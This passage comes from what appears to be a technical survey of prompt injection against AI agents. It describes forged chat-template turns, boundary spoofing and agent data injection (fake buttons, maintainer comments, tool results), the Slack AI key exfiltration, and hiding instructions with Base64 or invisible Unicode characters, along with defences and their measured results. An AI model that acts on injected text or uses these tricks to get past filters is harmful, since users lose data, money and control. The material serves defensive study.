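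| Kimi-K2 | 6% | 29% | 12% | 14% |
| Grok-2 | 6% | 19% | 24% | 25% |
| Average | 5% | 32% | 20% | 39% |

The template made the single request more successful against every model, raising its average success rate on InjecAgent from 15% to 46%. The dialogues had less consistent effects. With plain labels, they succeeded 61% of the time against Qwen-3 on AgentDojo, but on InjecAgent they did worse on average than the plain request. A dialogue also gives the model a reason to comply, so where the dialogues worked, their success can't all be attributed to the labels.

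These attacks reached the models through hosted services, where the provider's software decides whether a typed marker becomes a special token. The main results may therefore mix the first two cases. Other tests in *ChatInject* help to separate them:

- **Lookalike characters.** Replacing characters in the templates with near-identical ones from other alphabets removed almost all of the benefit. Success against GPT-oss fell from 51% to 0.3%, the same as for the plain request. A marker that only looks right to a person does nothing for the attacker.
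- **Damaged markers.** The researchers deleted, replaced or inserted characters at random, changing 10% of each template. A damaged marker can't become a special token, yet these attacks still beat the plain ones on all three models tested. Some markers will have survived intact, so this is good but not conclusive evidence that spelled-out tokens work.
- **Other models' templates.** GPT-4o's template is not public, but the GPT-oss template raised success against it on AgentDojo from 6% to 40%. OpenAI makes both models, so they may share some markers. GLM-4.5 was much more selective. On InjecAgent it followed 57% of attacks in its own template and at most 0.3% in any other.

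An attacker who doesn't know which model an agent uses can put several templates around the same request. This also worked better than the plain request on the three models tested, so keeping the model's name secret offers little protection.

Forged turns tend to disrupt the user's own task. This is a drawback for the attacker, because a user who asked for a summary and didn't get one has some reason to look at what happened. Qwen-3 completed 81% of AgentDojo's user tasks with no attack, 51% with the plain request in the data and 28% with the templated one.

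### Why ordinary text can pass for the user

The rewriting experiment that Willison describes comes from Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*. *AutoPI* cites their work as evidence that models attribute text to a source partly by its style. They looked for that attribution inside the models, in three steps:

1. They took passages of web text and put copies of each passage inside the markers of five roles: system, user, tool, the assistant's answer and the model's private reasoning.
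2. They ran a model on the copies, recorded its internal state at each token, and trained a simple linear classifier, called a probe, to predict the role from that state. The wording was the same in every role, so the probe could learn only what the markers changed.
3. They applied the probe to real conversations.

For a token t with internal state h, the probe gives a score that they call Userness:

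Userness(t) = Pr(user | h).

In four open-weight models, text written by real users kept an average Userness of 76% to 88% after the researchers moved it inside tool markers, while its "tool" score never exceeded 20%. A model that relied on markers would have given this text a Userness near zero, however it was written. In a short example conversation about gardening, the model's reasoning scored 85% as reasoning inside the correct markers, 83% with no markers, and 85% inside the user's markers.

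The score also predicted which attacks would work. Ye and colleagues wrote 212 wrappers for one fixed instruction to send out a file, and hid them in web pages that an agent had to summarise. Some wrappers used chat headers borrowed from other models. Others stated in ordinary English that the following text was from the user, so blocking special tokens would not stop them. Over 1,000 attempts, the agent sent the file in 2% of cases where the instruction had the lowest Userness and in 70% where it had the highest. Userness still predicted success after the researchers controlled for the role each wrapper claimed.

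An attacker can also imitate the model itself. Ye and colleagues took an injection that told an agent to upload a file of secrets and added forged reasoning in the target model's style. The injection alone worked 0% to 2% of the time on every model but one, where it reached 26%. With the forged reasoning, it worked 56% to 70% of the time. In a separate test with harmful chat requests, the argument in the forgery hardly mattered. Absurd reasons, such as the colour of the user's shirt, worked 60% of the time and plausible ones 63%. Rewriting the forgery to remove the reasoning style, while keeping the argument, cut success to 10%.

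Ye and colleagues conclude that models cannot distinguish text that sounds like a given role from text that actually comes from that role, but their measurements support a weaker claim. If models treated user-like text in a tool result exactly as they treat the user's own text, plain injections would work about as often as real requests, yet most of them failed. Ye and colleagues reply that models recognise common attacks they have memorised, which would explain why a new kind of forgery succeeded. However, *ChatInject* shows that copying the markers exactly can help an attacker a great deal, which would be unlikely if models ignored them. Markers and style probably both matter, in proportions that differ between models. The probes cover only models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, and the largest commercial models may behave differently.

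### A general attacker can miss this weakness

Testers often measure an agent's resistance with an adaptive attacker, which rewrites its attack based on the target's responses. A test in Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) suggests that such an attacker doesn't always discover forged turns by itself, even when they work well. According to *AutoPI*'s account of the test, Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood an adaptive attacker in 60% of tool-use scenarios at 150 attempts each. When Google restricted the attacker to inventing conversation turns, the model withstood it in only 36% of the same scenarios.

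The restricted attacker had fewer options and did better, so the general one must have missed attacks that were open to it. *AutoPI* puts the point in terms of survival rates. Let R(c) be the share of scenarios in which a model withstands the best attacks of class c. A test that covers only some classes, S, out of all classes, C, measures the lowest survival rate among those it tried, and

min over S of R(c) ≥ min over C of R(c).

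The measured figure is too high unless S includes the class of attack the model is weakest against. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, 60% was at least 24 percentage points too high. Even 36% is an upper limit, since another class might succeed more often. Someone choosing a model for the email assistant should therefore ask for both an overall score and a separate result for forged turns.

Google has a newer model than Gemini 3.8 Flash. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, a commentary on Google's report, the blogger thezvi quotes the company's statement that the newer model "significantly outperforms" Gemini 3.8 Flash on all tests. He also complains that Google keeps changing which older model it compares against so that the new one always wins. The improvement is plausible, but Google's statement doesn't give a new figure for forged turns.

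### Escaping and stripping reserved tokens

Escaping re-encodes a marker in untrusted text so that it has no special effect, while stripping deletes the marker. Either method can completely eliminate the first of the three cases, but neither works reliably against the third.

| Measure | Real special token | Spelled-out token | Loose imitation | Legitimate text it damages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokenise untrusted text with special tokens switched off | Stops it | No effect | No effect | None |
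| Delete known markers before tokenising | Stops those on the list | Stops exact copies | No effect | Code, manuals and bug reports that quote markers |
| Delete role labels such as "System:" | No effect | No effect | Stops the listed labels only | Transcripts, chat logs and support tickets |
| Reject any text that contains a marker | Stops those on the list | Stops exact copies | No effect | The whole message or file |

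Switching off special tokens is the careful method from the start of this section, and every deployment should use it. It makes markers ordinary text, much as a parameterised query makes quotation marks ordinary data in SQL, and it leaves the wording of the email unchanged. Unlike a database, though, a model can still follow a marker that it reads as ordinary text. Instruction-hierarchy training and structured queries are attempts to prevent this.

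A provider that hosts a model normally applies the template, so its customers depend on it to escape the input correctly. A team that runs an open-weight model has to check its own software. The team can put a marker's text in a harmless test email and look at the resulting token numbers. If the marker's reserved number appears among the email's tokens, the software is not escaping its input.

Stripping also covers some of the second case, but it is easy to evade. *ChatInject* tested this with damaged markers, and Chang, Jun and Lee conclude that fixed format filters are not enough. Deleting a marker can also join two halves of another that were on either side of it, so the filter has to repeat until nothing changes. It also has to cover the templates of other models, since those sometimes work too.

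A longer list of forbidden strings does more damage to legitimate mail. If a colleague sends the user code that builds chat templates, deleting the markers breaks the code, and if the user asks the assistant to forward the file, the recipient gets the broken version. The application can avoid this by stripping only the copy that the model reads and keeping the original for the mail tool, though the model's summary of the code may still be wrong.

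Deleting role labels has the same problem on a larger scale, because people often write "User:" and "System:" in ordinary documents. An attacker can also avoid the labels by writing a sentence that says who is speaking. Rejecting the whole message is even worse for an email assistant, because anyone who can add a marker to a shared thread can stop the assistant from reading that thread.

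## Boundary spoofing: forging where untrusted data ends

Boundary spoofing imitates the punctuation that shows the model where each piece of data begins and ends. An inbox search, for example, returns several emails, each with a sender, a subject and a body. The software separates these parts with ordinary punctuation, such as quotation marks, braces, tags and line breaks, which appears in the agent's context alongside role labels and reserved tokens.

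Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, describe three levels of wrapping. The outermost separates each tool call and its result from the next, the middle one separates the items in a result, and the innermost separates the fields of an item. In JSON, a common format for tool results, one email might look like this:

```
{"sender": "client@example.com", "subject": "Monday", "body": "Thanks for coming."}
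```

The mail service supplies the sender, but whoever wrote the email controls the subject and body. Only punctuation therefore separates data that the assistant relies on from text that a stranger wrote.

### How a parser and a model read the same marks

A parser is a program that splits text into parts by fixed rules. In JSON, a text value runs from one quotation mark to the next one that has no backslash before it. The mail tool escapes any quotation mark in an email's body by putting a backslash before it. The parser then treats the mark as part of the body, so the email's writer can't end the field early.

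A language model infers the structure from patterns it learned in training instead of applying this rule. It is usually right, but it can treat text that looks enough like the end of a field as the real end. *Structural Role Injection in Handlebars-Templated LLM Prompts* (2026) points out that developers who build prompts with tools made for web pages implicitly assume that escaping protects both the page and the prompt.

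Suppose the email assistant's software puts each email between an opening and a closing tag. The attacker sends one email, and the model receives this:

```
<email>
Thanks for this morning.
[forged closing tag]
[request to send the meeting notes to the outside address]
[forged opening tag]
Best wishes
</email>
```

Only the first and last tags are real. If the model processes the forged tags as real too, the text becomes two short emails with a sentence between them, and the model may treat that sentence as part of its task. *Prompt Fencing* (2025) gives a similar example, in which the attacker closes a restricted section and opens one with administrator privileges.

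This email misleads the model about where the untrusted data ends. Other boundary forgeries mislead it about which email, author or tool the data came from. Tag spoofing would instead label the request as coming from the user or the system, and this email has no such label.

People who attack email assistants use such forgeries. Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2025) report in *LLMail-Inject* that, against some defences, teams in their contest had to combine tailored instructions with blocks of text imitating separate emails.

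### Agent data injection

The forged tag above still introduces an instruction. In July 2026, Choi and colleagues at Seoul National University, the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign and the company Largosoft showed that an attacker can leave the instruction out, a method they call agent data injection.

Suppose the user asks the assistant to send the meeting notes to Alice, at the address in her latest email. The attacker's email contains [a forged second email from Alice that gives the attacker's address as her new one]. The assistant follows the user's instructions but sends the notes to the attacker.

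Choi and colleagues define the difference from an ordinary injection by what the model confuses the attacker's text with. Let M be the model, I its instructions, T the trusted data, U the untrusted data and A the attacker's text, which always arrives inside U. An injected order works when

M(I, T, U + A) ≈ M(I + A, T, U),

so the model produces nearly the same output as if A had been among its instructions. Injected data works when

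M(I, T, U + A) ≈ M(I, T + A, U),

so the output is nearly the same as if the mail service or another trusted tool had supplied A.

The forgery relies on what Choi and colleagues call probabilistic delimiter injection. A delimiter is a mark that separates pieces of data. In SQL injection, the attacker's delimiter has to be exactly right because a parser reads it, but a delimiter aimed at a model only has to be convincing enough for the model to treat it as a real boundary.

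The tests used questions about structured data, such as who sent an email or how many events a calendar contains. Across six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the attacker's false data appeared in the answer in 31% to 43% of attacks on JSON and 33% to 100% of attacks on web pages. The JSON attacks used escaped quotation marks, which a parser would have treated as ordinary text.

Other wrong marks worked about as well on JSON. GPT-5.2 accepted the false data in 42% of cases with escaped quotation marks, 43% with curly ones and 39% with dollar signs instead of quotation marks. It mattered more whether the fake data formed a complete item. Complete fake items succeeded 31% to 43% of the time, depending on the model, but loose fake fields that formed no valid item succeeded only 12% to 20% of the time. Exact marks did matter on web pages, where using the wrong ones cut the success rate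 against GPT-5.2 from 100% to between 20% and 53%.

This tolerance contrasts with the *ChatInject* tests, where lookalike characters removed almost all the benefit of a forged chat template. This is probably because the model has learned the chat template as one exact string, while its training data contains structured text in many formats, some of it badly written.

### Three demonstrations

**A reused button identifier.** A browser agent's software usually gives the model a summary of a web page instead of the whole page. The summary numbers every button and piece of text, and the software keeps a private table that links each number to the real element. When the model outputs a command to click number 7, the software looks up 7 in the table and clicks the matching element.

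Choi and colleagues posted a product review containing a line in the page summary's format, which described a "Read More" button but gave it the number of the real "Buy Now" button. When a user asked the agent to summarise the reviews, the model tried to open the rest of a review, and the software clicked "Buy Now" instead. The attacker could predict the number because the software numbers elements in order. The attack worked on Claude in Chrome, Google's Antigravity and the open-source Nanobrowser.

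Developers often ask a coding agent to apply a fix from a discussion on GitHub, a site that hosts software projects. Anyone can comment there, so a careful developer tells the agent to apply only the fix from a maintainer, one of the people who run the project. The attacker posts a comment whose text contains [a fake second comment, with a maintainer's name and role, recommending a command]. Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI all attributed the command to the maintainer and ran it on the developer's machine once the developer approved it.

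An attacker can also forge the record of a check. In this case, the user asks the agent to review a proposed code change and merge it if it looks good. The agent reads the change's description first and would normally fetch the code next. The attacker's description contains a fake tool call that fetches the code, followed by a fake result showing a harmless change. The agent acts as if it had already fetched the code, so it approves the harmless version and merges the malicious one. The same three coding agents were vulnerable.

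The technique also works on email. When Choi and colleagues connected ChatGPT and Claude to a mailbox and asked who had sent a message, both named the forged sender.

An attacker needs to know the agent's format. If the software runs on the user's machine, the attacker can learn the format by reading the code or watching the output. ChatGPT and Claude build their email format on company servers, so the researchers had to get the models to reveal it. Choi told The Hacker News that this worked on GPT, Claude and Gemini, though the effort varied. Choi also said that a company's smaller models, which are easier to trick, tend to share the format of its larger ones. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic confirmed that the attack is valid. Choi had not heard of a fix, and The Hacker News found no public report of anyone using the attack outside research.

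### Why checks for instructions miss false facts

To test defences, Choi and colleagues added 108 data attacks to AgentDojo and ran them against an agent built on GPT-5.2.

| Defence | What it does | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None added | Relies on the model's own training | 49% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | Scans incoming text for injected instructions | 50% |
| AlignmentCheck | Asks a model whether each action fits the user's request | 45% |
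| IsolateGPT | Makes a plan before reading outside data | 41% |
| Random field names | Adds a random code to the name of each field | 29% |
| CaMeL, no policy | Keeps untrusted data away from the model that chooses tools | 25% |
| CaMeL, normal | Also tracks where each value came from | 23% |
| Progent | Restricts tool calls by written rules | 22% |
| CaMeL, strict | Also tracks indirect influence between values | 0% |

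Prompt Guard 2 caught none of the 108 attacks, though it caught 35% of AgentDojo's ordinary injections. This kind of filter looks for text such as "ignore previous instructions", and a false statement about who wrote an email contains nothing like that.

AlignmentCheck fails for a different reason. It compares the agent's action with the user's request, and the two match because the user did ask for the notes to go to Alice. It allowed 94 of the attacks and referred the other 14 to a person. It identified the injected data as the problem in only one of those 14, so the person reviewing the other 13 would have been looking for the wrong problem.

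The 935 ordinary injections in AgentDojo succeeded 0.2% of the time against the same agent with no added defence. The gap between 0.2% and 49% probably overstates how much better models generally resist injected orders than false data. AgentDojo's injections are public templates that model makers have had time to train against, while the data attacks were new. Some of the successful data attacks also led only to a wrong answer, such as a false total for a list of transactions. All six models in the study date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

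### When the confirmation prompt repeats the lie

Several of these agents asked the user before acting, but their prompts gave the user little information. Claude in Chrome's prompt named the website but not the button. Claude Code's prompt for the malicious command described it as installing a package "as suggested by maintainer". Its prompt for the merge gave the number of the code change but didn't show which code the agent had reviewed.

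*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that a generic request to "continue" hides what the user is deciding. But more detail doesn't help if the model supplies it, because the detail may come from an attacker, as the specific claim in the prompt about the maintainer did.

A better confirmation prompt would take its facts from the software's own records. The browser agent's private table pointed to the real button, so the software could have asked the user whether to click "Buy Now". An email assistant could show the full address the mail tool is about to use and whether the user has ever written to it. The user would still have to notice that the address isn't Alice's.

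### The counterfeit error message in Slack AI

A test in August 2024 used a false error message to trick a user of Slack AI in a similar way. Slack AI answers questions about the messages in a company's Slack workspace. In the test, described in PromptArmor's *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection*, the user kept an API key, a secret code for accessing a service, in a private channel. An attacker with an account in the same workspace could not read that channel but could create a public one, and Slack AI searched public channels that the user had never joined.

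The attacker posted a message that looked like an entry for the key and contained an instruction to answer with an error message and a link containing the real key. When the user asked for the key, Slack AI found both messages and replied "Error loading message", followed by a link to "reauthenticate". Clicking the link sent the key to the attacker's site. The answer cited only the user's own private channel, so nothing in it pointed to the attacker.

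Damianakis and Psounis classify the attack as a command combined with a fake error message. It differs from agent data injection because the model still had to follow an instruction. The fake error then gave the user an innocent reason to click.

PromptArmor reported the problem on 14 August. Five days later Slack judged the evidence insufficient and replied that searching public channels was intended behaviour. The report became public on 20 August, and Slack (2024) released a patch the same day. It described the circumstances as "very limited and specific" and had no evidence of unauthorised access to customer data.

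### Unpredictable markers

One remedy is to strip untrusted text of anything that looks like a delimiter. Choi and colleagues found that this cut the attack success rate to 0–3% on JSON and 0–27% on web pages. But the filter had to remove so many characters that it damaged links and file paths. The share of harmless JSON questions that the models answered correctly fell from 81–85% to 68–72%.

Another approach leaves the email alone and makes the real markers hard to copy. Spotlighting, a set of techniques for marking untrusted text, can do this with a random suffix. Dorzhiev and Liu (2026), in *Strengthening Polymorphic Prompt Assembling*, generate a new pair of markers for every request. Each marker contains a code computed as

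code = first 24 characters of SHA-256(BEGIN or END, time, session, random number).

SHA-256 is a standard function that turns any input into a string that looks random. Each character has 16 possible values, so there are 16²⁴, or about 8 × 10²⁸, possible 24-character codes. An attacker who writes an email beforehand has practically no chance of including the right one.

Dorzhiev and Liu compared these markers with pairs from a fixed public list. Against Llama 3.3 70B, an attack that combined altered spelling with urgency succeeded 88% of the time with the listed pairs and 38% with the new markers. On DeepSeek-V4-Flash the rate fell from 45% to 38%, which could be due to chance. It isn't clear that unpredictability caused even the larger drop. The attack text was fixed and no marker leaked in any of these runs, so the attacker wasn't using a stolen marker in either condition. The new markers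 may instead have been clearer to the model than some on the list.

The 38% also shows the method's main limit, which is that an attacker doesn't have to forge the boundary if the model will follow a request inside it. The markers can also leak. The model repeated them every time the text asked it to. If the markers change with each request, leaked ones are useless to an attacker afterwards. But an agent may read many emails during one request, so its software should generate a new pair for each tool result.

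*LTBD* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) marks the start and end of the instructions and of the untrusted data with four new tokens that nobody can type. A model converts every token into a list of numbers before processing it, and *LTBD* trains only the numbers for these four. If an attacker copies a marker's name, the model receives ordinary tokens with different numbers. Attacks that forged the markers this way succeeded at most 0.5% of the time on each of the four models tested.

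That is a strong result against forged copies, but it has limits. The models have only 7 to 8 billion parameters, the training included the same five forgery patterns as the test, and a team needs access to a model's internals to add the tokens. The test also covered only injected instructions. Agent data injection crosses boundaries inside the untrusted region, such as the one between an email's sender and its body, and one pair of markers around the whole tool result does not protect them.

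### Identifiers an attacker cannot guess

Random codes can protect these inner boundaries if the software attaches them to individual fields and items. ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser agent, resisted the "Buy Now" attack because it gives each page element a random identifier, so the attacker had no valid identifier to reuse for the fake button.

Choi and colleagues tested the idea on all six models. For JSON, they added a random code to each field name and told the model to trust only fields that had it. For web pages, they replaced the element numbers. The figures are ranges across the models.

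| Condition | JSON | Web page |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary names and numbers | 31–43% | 33–100% |
| Random codes, attacker has no code | 0–3% | 0% |
| Random codes, attacker has the right code | 0–3% | 60–100% |

On web pages, the protection depends entirely on keeping the code secret. With JSON, the attack failed even when it used the right code, so something other than secrecy must have helped, perhaps the added instruction about which fields to trust.

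Random codes did less well in the full agent test, where they reduced attack success from 49% to 29%. Most of the attacks that still worked added a fake item to a list that the agent processed as a whole. If the user asks for the total of all payments, the model may add a forged payment to the sum without looking at the codes. The method also needs named fields or numbered items, so it can't protect free text such as a Markdown document. The codes made the agent only slightly less useful. It completed 83% of its ordinary tasks with them and 87% without.

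### Provenance kept outside the text

Provenance is a record of where a piece of data came from. If ordinary software keeps that record separately, nothing an attacker writes in an email can change it.

*SPILLWAY* (2026) uses this idea to check destinations. Before a tool acts, the software compares the tool's target with the user's request and with typed fields in the results of read-only tools. Typed fields are those with a declared meaning. In the email assistant, Alice's address in the sender field of a genuine email could count as a typed field, but an address in a forged email would not, because the software treats the forged email as part of one long body.

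Such a rule blocks some legitimate requests. If Alice really gives a new address in the body of her email, the software won't find that address in a typed field. The designer also has to choose carefully which fields to accept. The attacker's email has a genuine sender field too, so a rule that allows mail to anyone who has written to the user would allow mail to the attacker.

Tool results need a similar check. In *From Recon to Free Flights*, Amit (2026) describes an attacker who uses forged tool results to get a fictional travel agent to book a flight without payment. Amit proposes that the booking system look up the transaction in its own database instead of relying on the agent's account of it. The lookup should also confirm that the payment was for this booking, or the attacker could supply the transaction number of a different payment.

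Provenance labels can go missing as data moves between components. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) reports a test of labels on an agent's stored memories. With 10% of the labels missing, no attack succeeded, but the share of legitimate actions that went through fell from 100% to 89%. With 20% missing, it fell to 81%. False labels are more dangerous than missing ones because the software acts on them.

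CaMeL applies information-flow control by attaching labels to data and tracking them through each step. In tests by Choi and colleagues, its normal version let 23% of attacks through, and they found a fault that made values lose their labels when a second model extracted them from tool results. The strict version stopped every attack, but the agent then completed only 37% of its ordinary tasks.

Even a perfect label can't show that a statement from a genuine source is false. If an attacker takes over Alice's mailbox and sends a message from it giving a new address, the sender field and every label on the message will still be correct.

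## Encoding evasion: hiding instructions from filters

Many applications run incoming text through a filter before the model reads it. In encoding evasion, the attacker writes the instruction in a form that the model can read but the filter doesn't recognise.

Suppose a filter blocks any email containing the harmless phrase "say hello", which stands in here for an attacker's request. The attacker can write the phrase in Base64, a common encoding that represents data with a fixed set of letters, digits and symbols. The phrase becomes `c2F5IGhlbGxv`, and the filter finds no match. The model may still read the string, because its training data included a lot of Base64. *Unvalidated Trust* (2025) traces the weakness to a gap between where a filter inspects text and where the text is later decoded.

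The attack needs three things to go right:

Pr(success) = Pr(filter misses) × Pr(model decodes, given a miss) × Pr(model obeys, given that it decodes).

A test of filters measures only the first factor. An encoding that gets past every filter still fails if the model can't decode it, or decodes it but doesn't follow the instructions.

### Hidden from people or hidden from software

*The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* (2026) lists three things attackers hide instructions from: human readers, filters, and the model's own attention to safety. Page styling, such as white text on a white page, hides text only from human readers, so it is a matter of delivery. Base64 hides text from filters that search for phrases, though a person can still see the odd string. Invisible Unicode characters hide text from both people and filters.

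Some results combine encoding with other ways of hiding instructions. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), a report on a large public contest, puts page styling, Base64 and invisible characters in one category. Attacks in that category succeeded 3.4% of the time, compared with 3.7% for forged conversation turns, but the 3.4% figure doesn't measure how well encoding works by itself.

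### The families

| Family | "Say hello" in this form | What a filter needs to recover it |
|---|---|---|
| Standard encoding | `c2F5IGhlbGxv` (Base64) | The standard decoder |
| Simple cipher | fnl uryyb (ROT13, which moves each letter 13 places) | A guess at the cipher |
| Look-alike characters | sаy hello, with a Cyrillic а | A table of look-alikes |
| Invisible characters | Nothing visible | The characters' numbers |
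| Pieces | a = "say", b = "hello", now do a + b | The attacker's rule for joining them |
| Data or code | `{"action": "say", "text": "hello"}` | An understanding of the format |
| Another language | Dis bonjour | A translation, or a filter that knows French |
| Paraphrase | Greet the reader | An understanding of the meaning |

Damianakis and Psounis also include burying the instruction in irrelevant text and attaching a meaningless string that an optimiser has found to make models comply. They count an instruction written as data as obfuscation only if the format doesn't suggest where the instruction came from. If the formatting makes it look like a configuration file or a tool result, the attack is boundary spoofing.

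Attacks that use look-alike or invisible characters exploit Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number called a code point. The Latin a and the Cyrillic а look identical but have different code points, so a search for one doesn't find the other. The Unicode Consortium publishes a list of such pairs, which covers about 6,565 characters according to paultendo's *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters*.

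Attackers have at least three ways to write invisibly:

- **Tag characters** copy the ordinary English letters, digits and punctuation. Adding E0000 (in hexadecimal) to a letter's number gives its invisible twin, so h, number 68, becomes E0068.
- **Zero-width characters** take up no space on the screen. Two of them can stand for 0 and 1, and eight in a row spell one letter.
- **Variation selectors** normally change how the preceding character looks. There are 256 of them, as *Imperceptible Jailbreaking against Large Language Models* (2025) notes, and Embrace The Red's *Sneaky Bits* describes how this allows one for each possible value of a byte, which is enough to encode any file.

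### Do models follow what they decode?

*Reverse CAPTCHA* (Graves, 2026) tested this with invisible text. Each of 30 trivia questions contained a hidden instruction to reply with a different word, so the answer showed whether the model had followed it. Graves varied the encoding (tag characters or zero-width binary), the hints in the system prompt about how to decode it, and whether the model could run Python code. Five models from OpenAI and Anthropic produced 8,308 answers.

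With no hints and no code tool, the models followed the hidden text at most 1.1% of the time. With the tool but no hints, they followed it 0% to 11% of the time. With both, the rate reached 98% to 100% for the most susceptible combinations of model and encoding. Averaged over all the hidden-text conditions, the tool raised compliance from 17% to 71% for Claude Sonnet 4, from 0.1% to 21% for GPT-5.2, and from 0.1% to 1.6% for GPT-4o-mini. The models typically wrote a few lines of code to decode the characters and then followed the decoded instructions.

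Compliance also depended on the encoding. With tools and hints, GPT-5.2 followed about 70% of the zero-width instructions and almost none of the tag instructions. Claude Opus 4 followed every tag instruction and 48% to 68% of the zero-width ones. An attacker who doesn't know which model an agent uses can include both encodings.

Graves treats the hinted results as a measure of ability, since someone who controls only a document can't write decoding rules into the system prompt. But an attacker can put a hint in the document. Embrace The Red's *Amazon Q Developer for VS Code Vulnerable to Invisible Prompt Injection* describes an attack on Amazon's coding assistant in which the attacker made the attack more reliable by adding a short visible phrase instructing the assistant to decode and run what followed. A coding agent is therefore more exposed than the email assistant, which has no tool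 for running code, though a filter can also look for the visible hint.

An attacker doesn't need to explain an encoding that the model can already read. *Poisoned Skills* (2026) reports a test of seven models in which jailbreaks, texts meant to get a model past its safety training, were planted in the files that tell agents how to work. On average, the jailbreaks succeeded 44.8% of the time in ordinary wording, 43.4% with zero-width characters added and 30.1% with words spelled by their sound. Neither disguise made the jailbreaks more effective against the models, so disguise helps an attacker only if there is a filter to evade. Zero-width characters would provide that evasion with almost no drop in the success rate, while phonetic spelling would reduce it by about a third.

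A model can also do more than the user asked. *Unvalidated Trust* reports that when researchers presented a Base64 sentence as a riddle, the model often decoded it and in some cases went further, although it had been told only to decode. The model had no tools in this test, so the result does not show that it would take a harmful action.

### Why stronger models can be both more and less exposed

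Small models often resist encoded text because they can't read it. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026), none of the models tested could decode ROT13, and Llama-3.1-8B couldn't decode Base64 either. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) gives success rates for harmful requests on five open models with 2 to 14 billion parameters: 0% for ROT13, 0% to 1.5% for Base64, and up to 9% when the researchers just removed the vowels. The ROT13 result is weak evidence of safety if these models couldn't read the request.

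A stronger model decodes more attacks, which raises the second factor in the formula, while better training against injections lowers the third. In an invented example, a weak model that decodes 5% of attacks and obeys 60% of those is compromised 3% of the time. A stronger model that decodes 90% and obeys 40% of those is compromised 36% of the time. A model that decodes every attack but obeys only 5% is compromised 5% of the time.

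The evidence for the first half of this pattern is fairly good. *ICL CIPHERS* (2025) found signs inside models that they decode substituted text, and in Graves's test hidden text had the least effect on the weakest model, GPT-4o-mini. The evidence that resistance carries over to decoded text is mixed. When the hidden text included a command to ignore previous instructions, compliance fell from 32% to 24% for Claude Opus 4 and from 12% to 6% for GPT-5.2, which suggests that they recognised a familiar attack after decoding it. For Claude Sonnet 4, however, compliance rose from 44% to 60%. All of these models are now old. A team that upgrades its model should repeat its tests with encoded attacks, since the old model may have been safe only because it could not decode them.

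### One string through a normalisation pipeline

Normalisation rewrites text in a standard form so that a filter has fewer variants to recognise. For example, an email might contain "say hello" in Base64, further disguised by full-width forms (used in East Asian typography) for the first four characters of the encoded text and a zero-width space in the middle.

| Step | Text afterwards |
|---|---|
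| Email arrives | ｃ２Ｆ５IGhl[zero-width space]bGxv |
| 1. Unicode normalisation | c2F5IGhl[zero-width space]bGxv |
| 2. Removal of invisible characters | c2F5IGhlbGxv |
| 3. Detection and decoding | say hello |
| 4. Inspection | The filter finds the phrase and blocks the email |

**Unicode normalisation** replaces variants of a character with the plain one. The form used here, NFKC, converts full-width letters, circled numbers, superscripts and joined letters. It doesn't change a Cyrillic а, which is a distinct letter, so look-alikes need a separate check. paultendo points out that the published list of look-alikes is meant for detection, not for rewriting text. Using it to rewrite a Russian email would turn real words into nonsense. A single word that mixes Latin and Cyrillic letters is a better warning sign.

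NFKC can also change what a text means. It turns "10⁵ units" into "105 units", and the Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2026) warns against applying it blindly to arbitrary text. The application should therefore normalise a copy for the filter and leave the model's copy unchanged. It should normalise after assembling the text, because joining two normalised strings can produce one that isn't normalised.

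**Removal of invisible characters** should also apply to the model's copy, or the model will still receive the hidden text. Normalisation isn't enough, because it leaves tag characters in place. As with chat-template markers, the program has to repeat the removal until nothing changes. AWS's *Defending LLM applications against Unicode character smuggling* explains that Java stores each tag character as two halves. Deleting one character can therefore join the halves of another on either side of it. The program should also delete any stray halves.

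To **detect and decode** Base64, a filter can check that a string's length is a multiple of four, that it uses only the Base64 alphabet, and that it decodes to readable text. `c2F5IGhlbGxv` passes all three tests and decodes to "say hello". The last test is needed because many ordinary words pass the first two. "Mail" does, for example, but it decodes to three bytes that aren't text. *Broken-Token* (2025) proposes a more general measure, the average number of characters per token. A tokenizer usually has a single token for a common word but breaks an unfamiliar string into small pieces, so encoded text tends to have a lower average. This measure can help a filter detect encoded text but doesn't decode it.

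**Inspection** then has to be based on the decoded text, because encoding alone doesn't prove an attack. *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026) pairs risky and harmless uses of the same forms. A filter that blocked every string that looked encoded would block harmless examples such as a request to decode "Hello World", a question about why spaces appear as %20 in web addresses, and an order number, A7B3D, that looks random.

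The application shouldn't pass the decoded version to the model in place of the original. If the filter misses the instruction, the model will receive it already decoded, when it might not have been able to decode the original itself.

### The flags of England, Scotland and Wales

Tag characters almost never appear in ordinary mail, so a rule that looks for them gives few false alarms. The main exception is a small group of flag emoji. The England flag displays as one picture but is made of seven characters: a black flag, the tag letters g, b, e, n and g, and a "cancel tag" that ends the sequence. Scotland's flag uses the tag letters gbsct, and Wales's uses gbwls.

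If a colleague puts the Welsh flag emoji, which contains tag characters, in an email about a rugby match, a rule that rejects any message with those characters would block the email. A rule that deletes the characters would let it through with a plain black flag, which AWS considers a minor loss for most businesses.

An application that needs the flags can make an exception for them, but if the exception covers anything between a black flag and a cancel tag, an attacker can hide the whole instruction there, as trackr.live's *Unicode Tag Smuggling Is Prompt Injection With a Byte Signature* points out. The Unicode Consortium limits a valid sequence to 32 characters, but that still leaves room for 30 hidden characters in each flag. Ignoring short runs of tag characters has a similar weakness, because an attacker can split the instruction into short runs. The safer rule keeps the three exact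 sequences and deletes every other tag character.

Other invisible characters are harder to delete safely. A zero-width joiner combines the cat and black square emoji into a single black cat, and deleting it only separates the two emoji. But some Indian scripts use the same joiner in ordinary writing. Graves therefore recommends looking for the patterns that encode hidden text rather than deleting every zero-width character.

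### Where decoding has to stop

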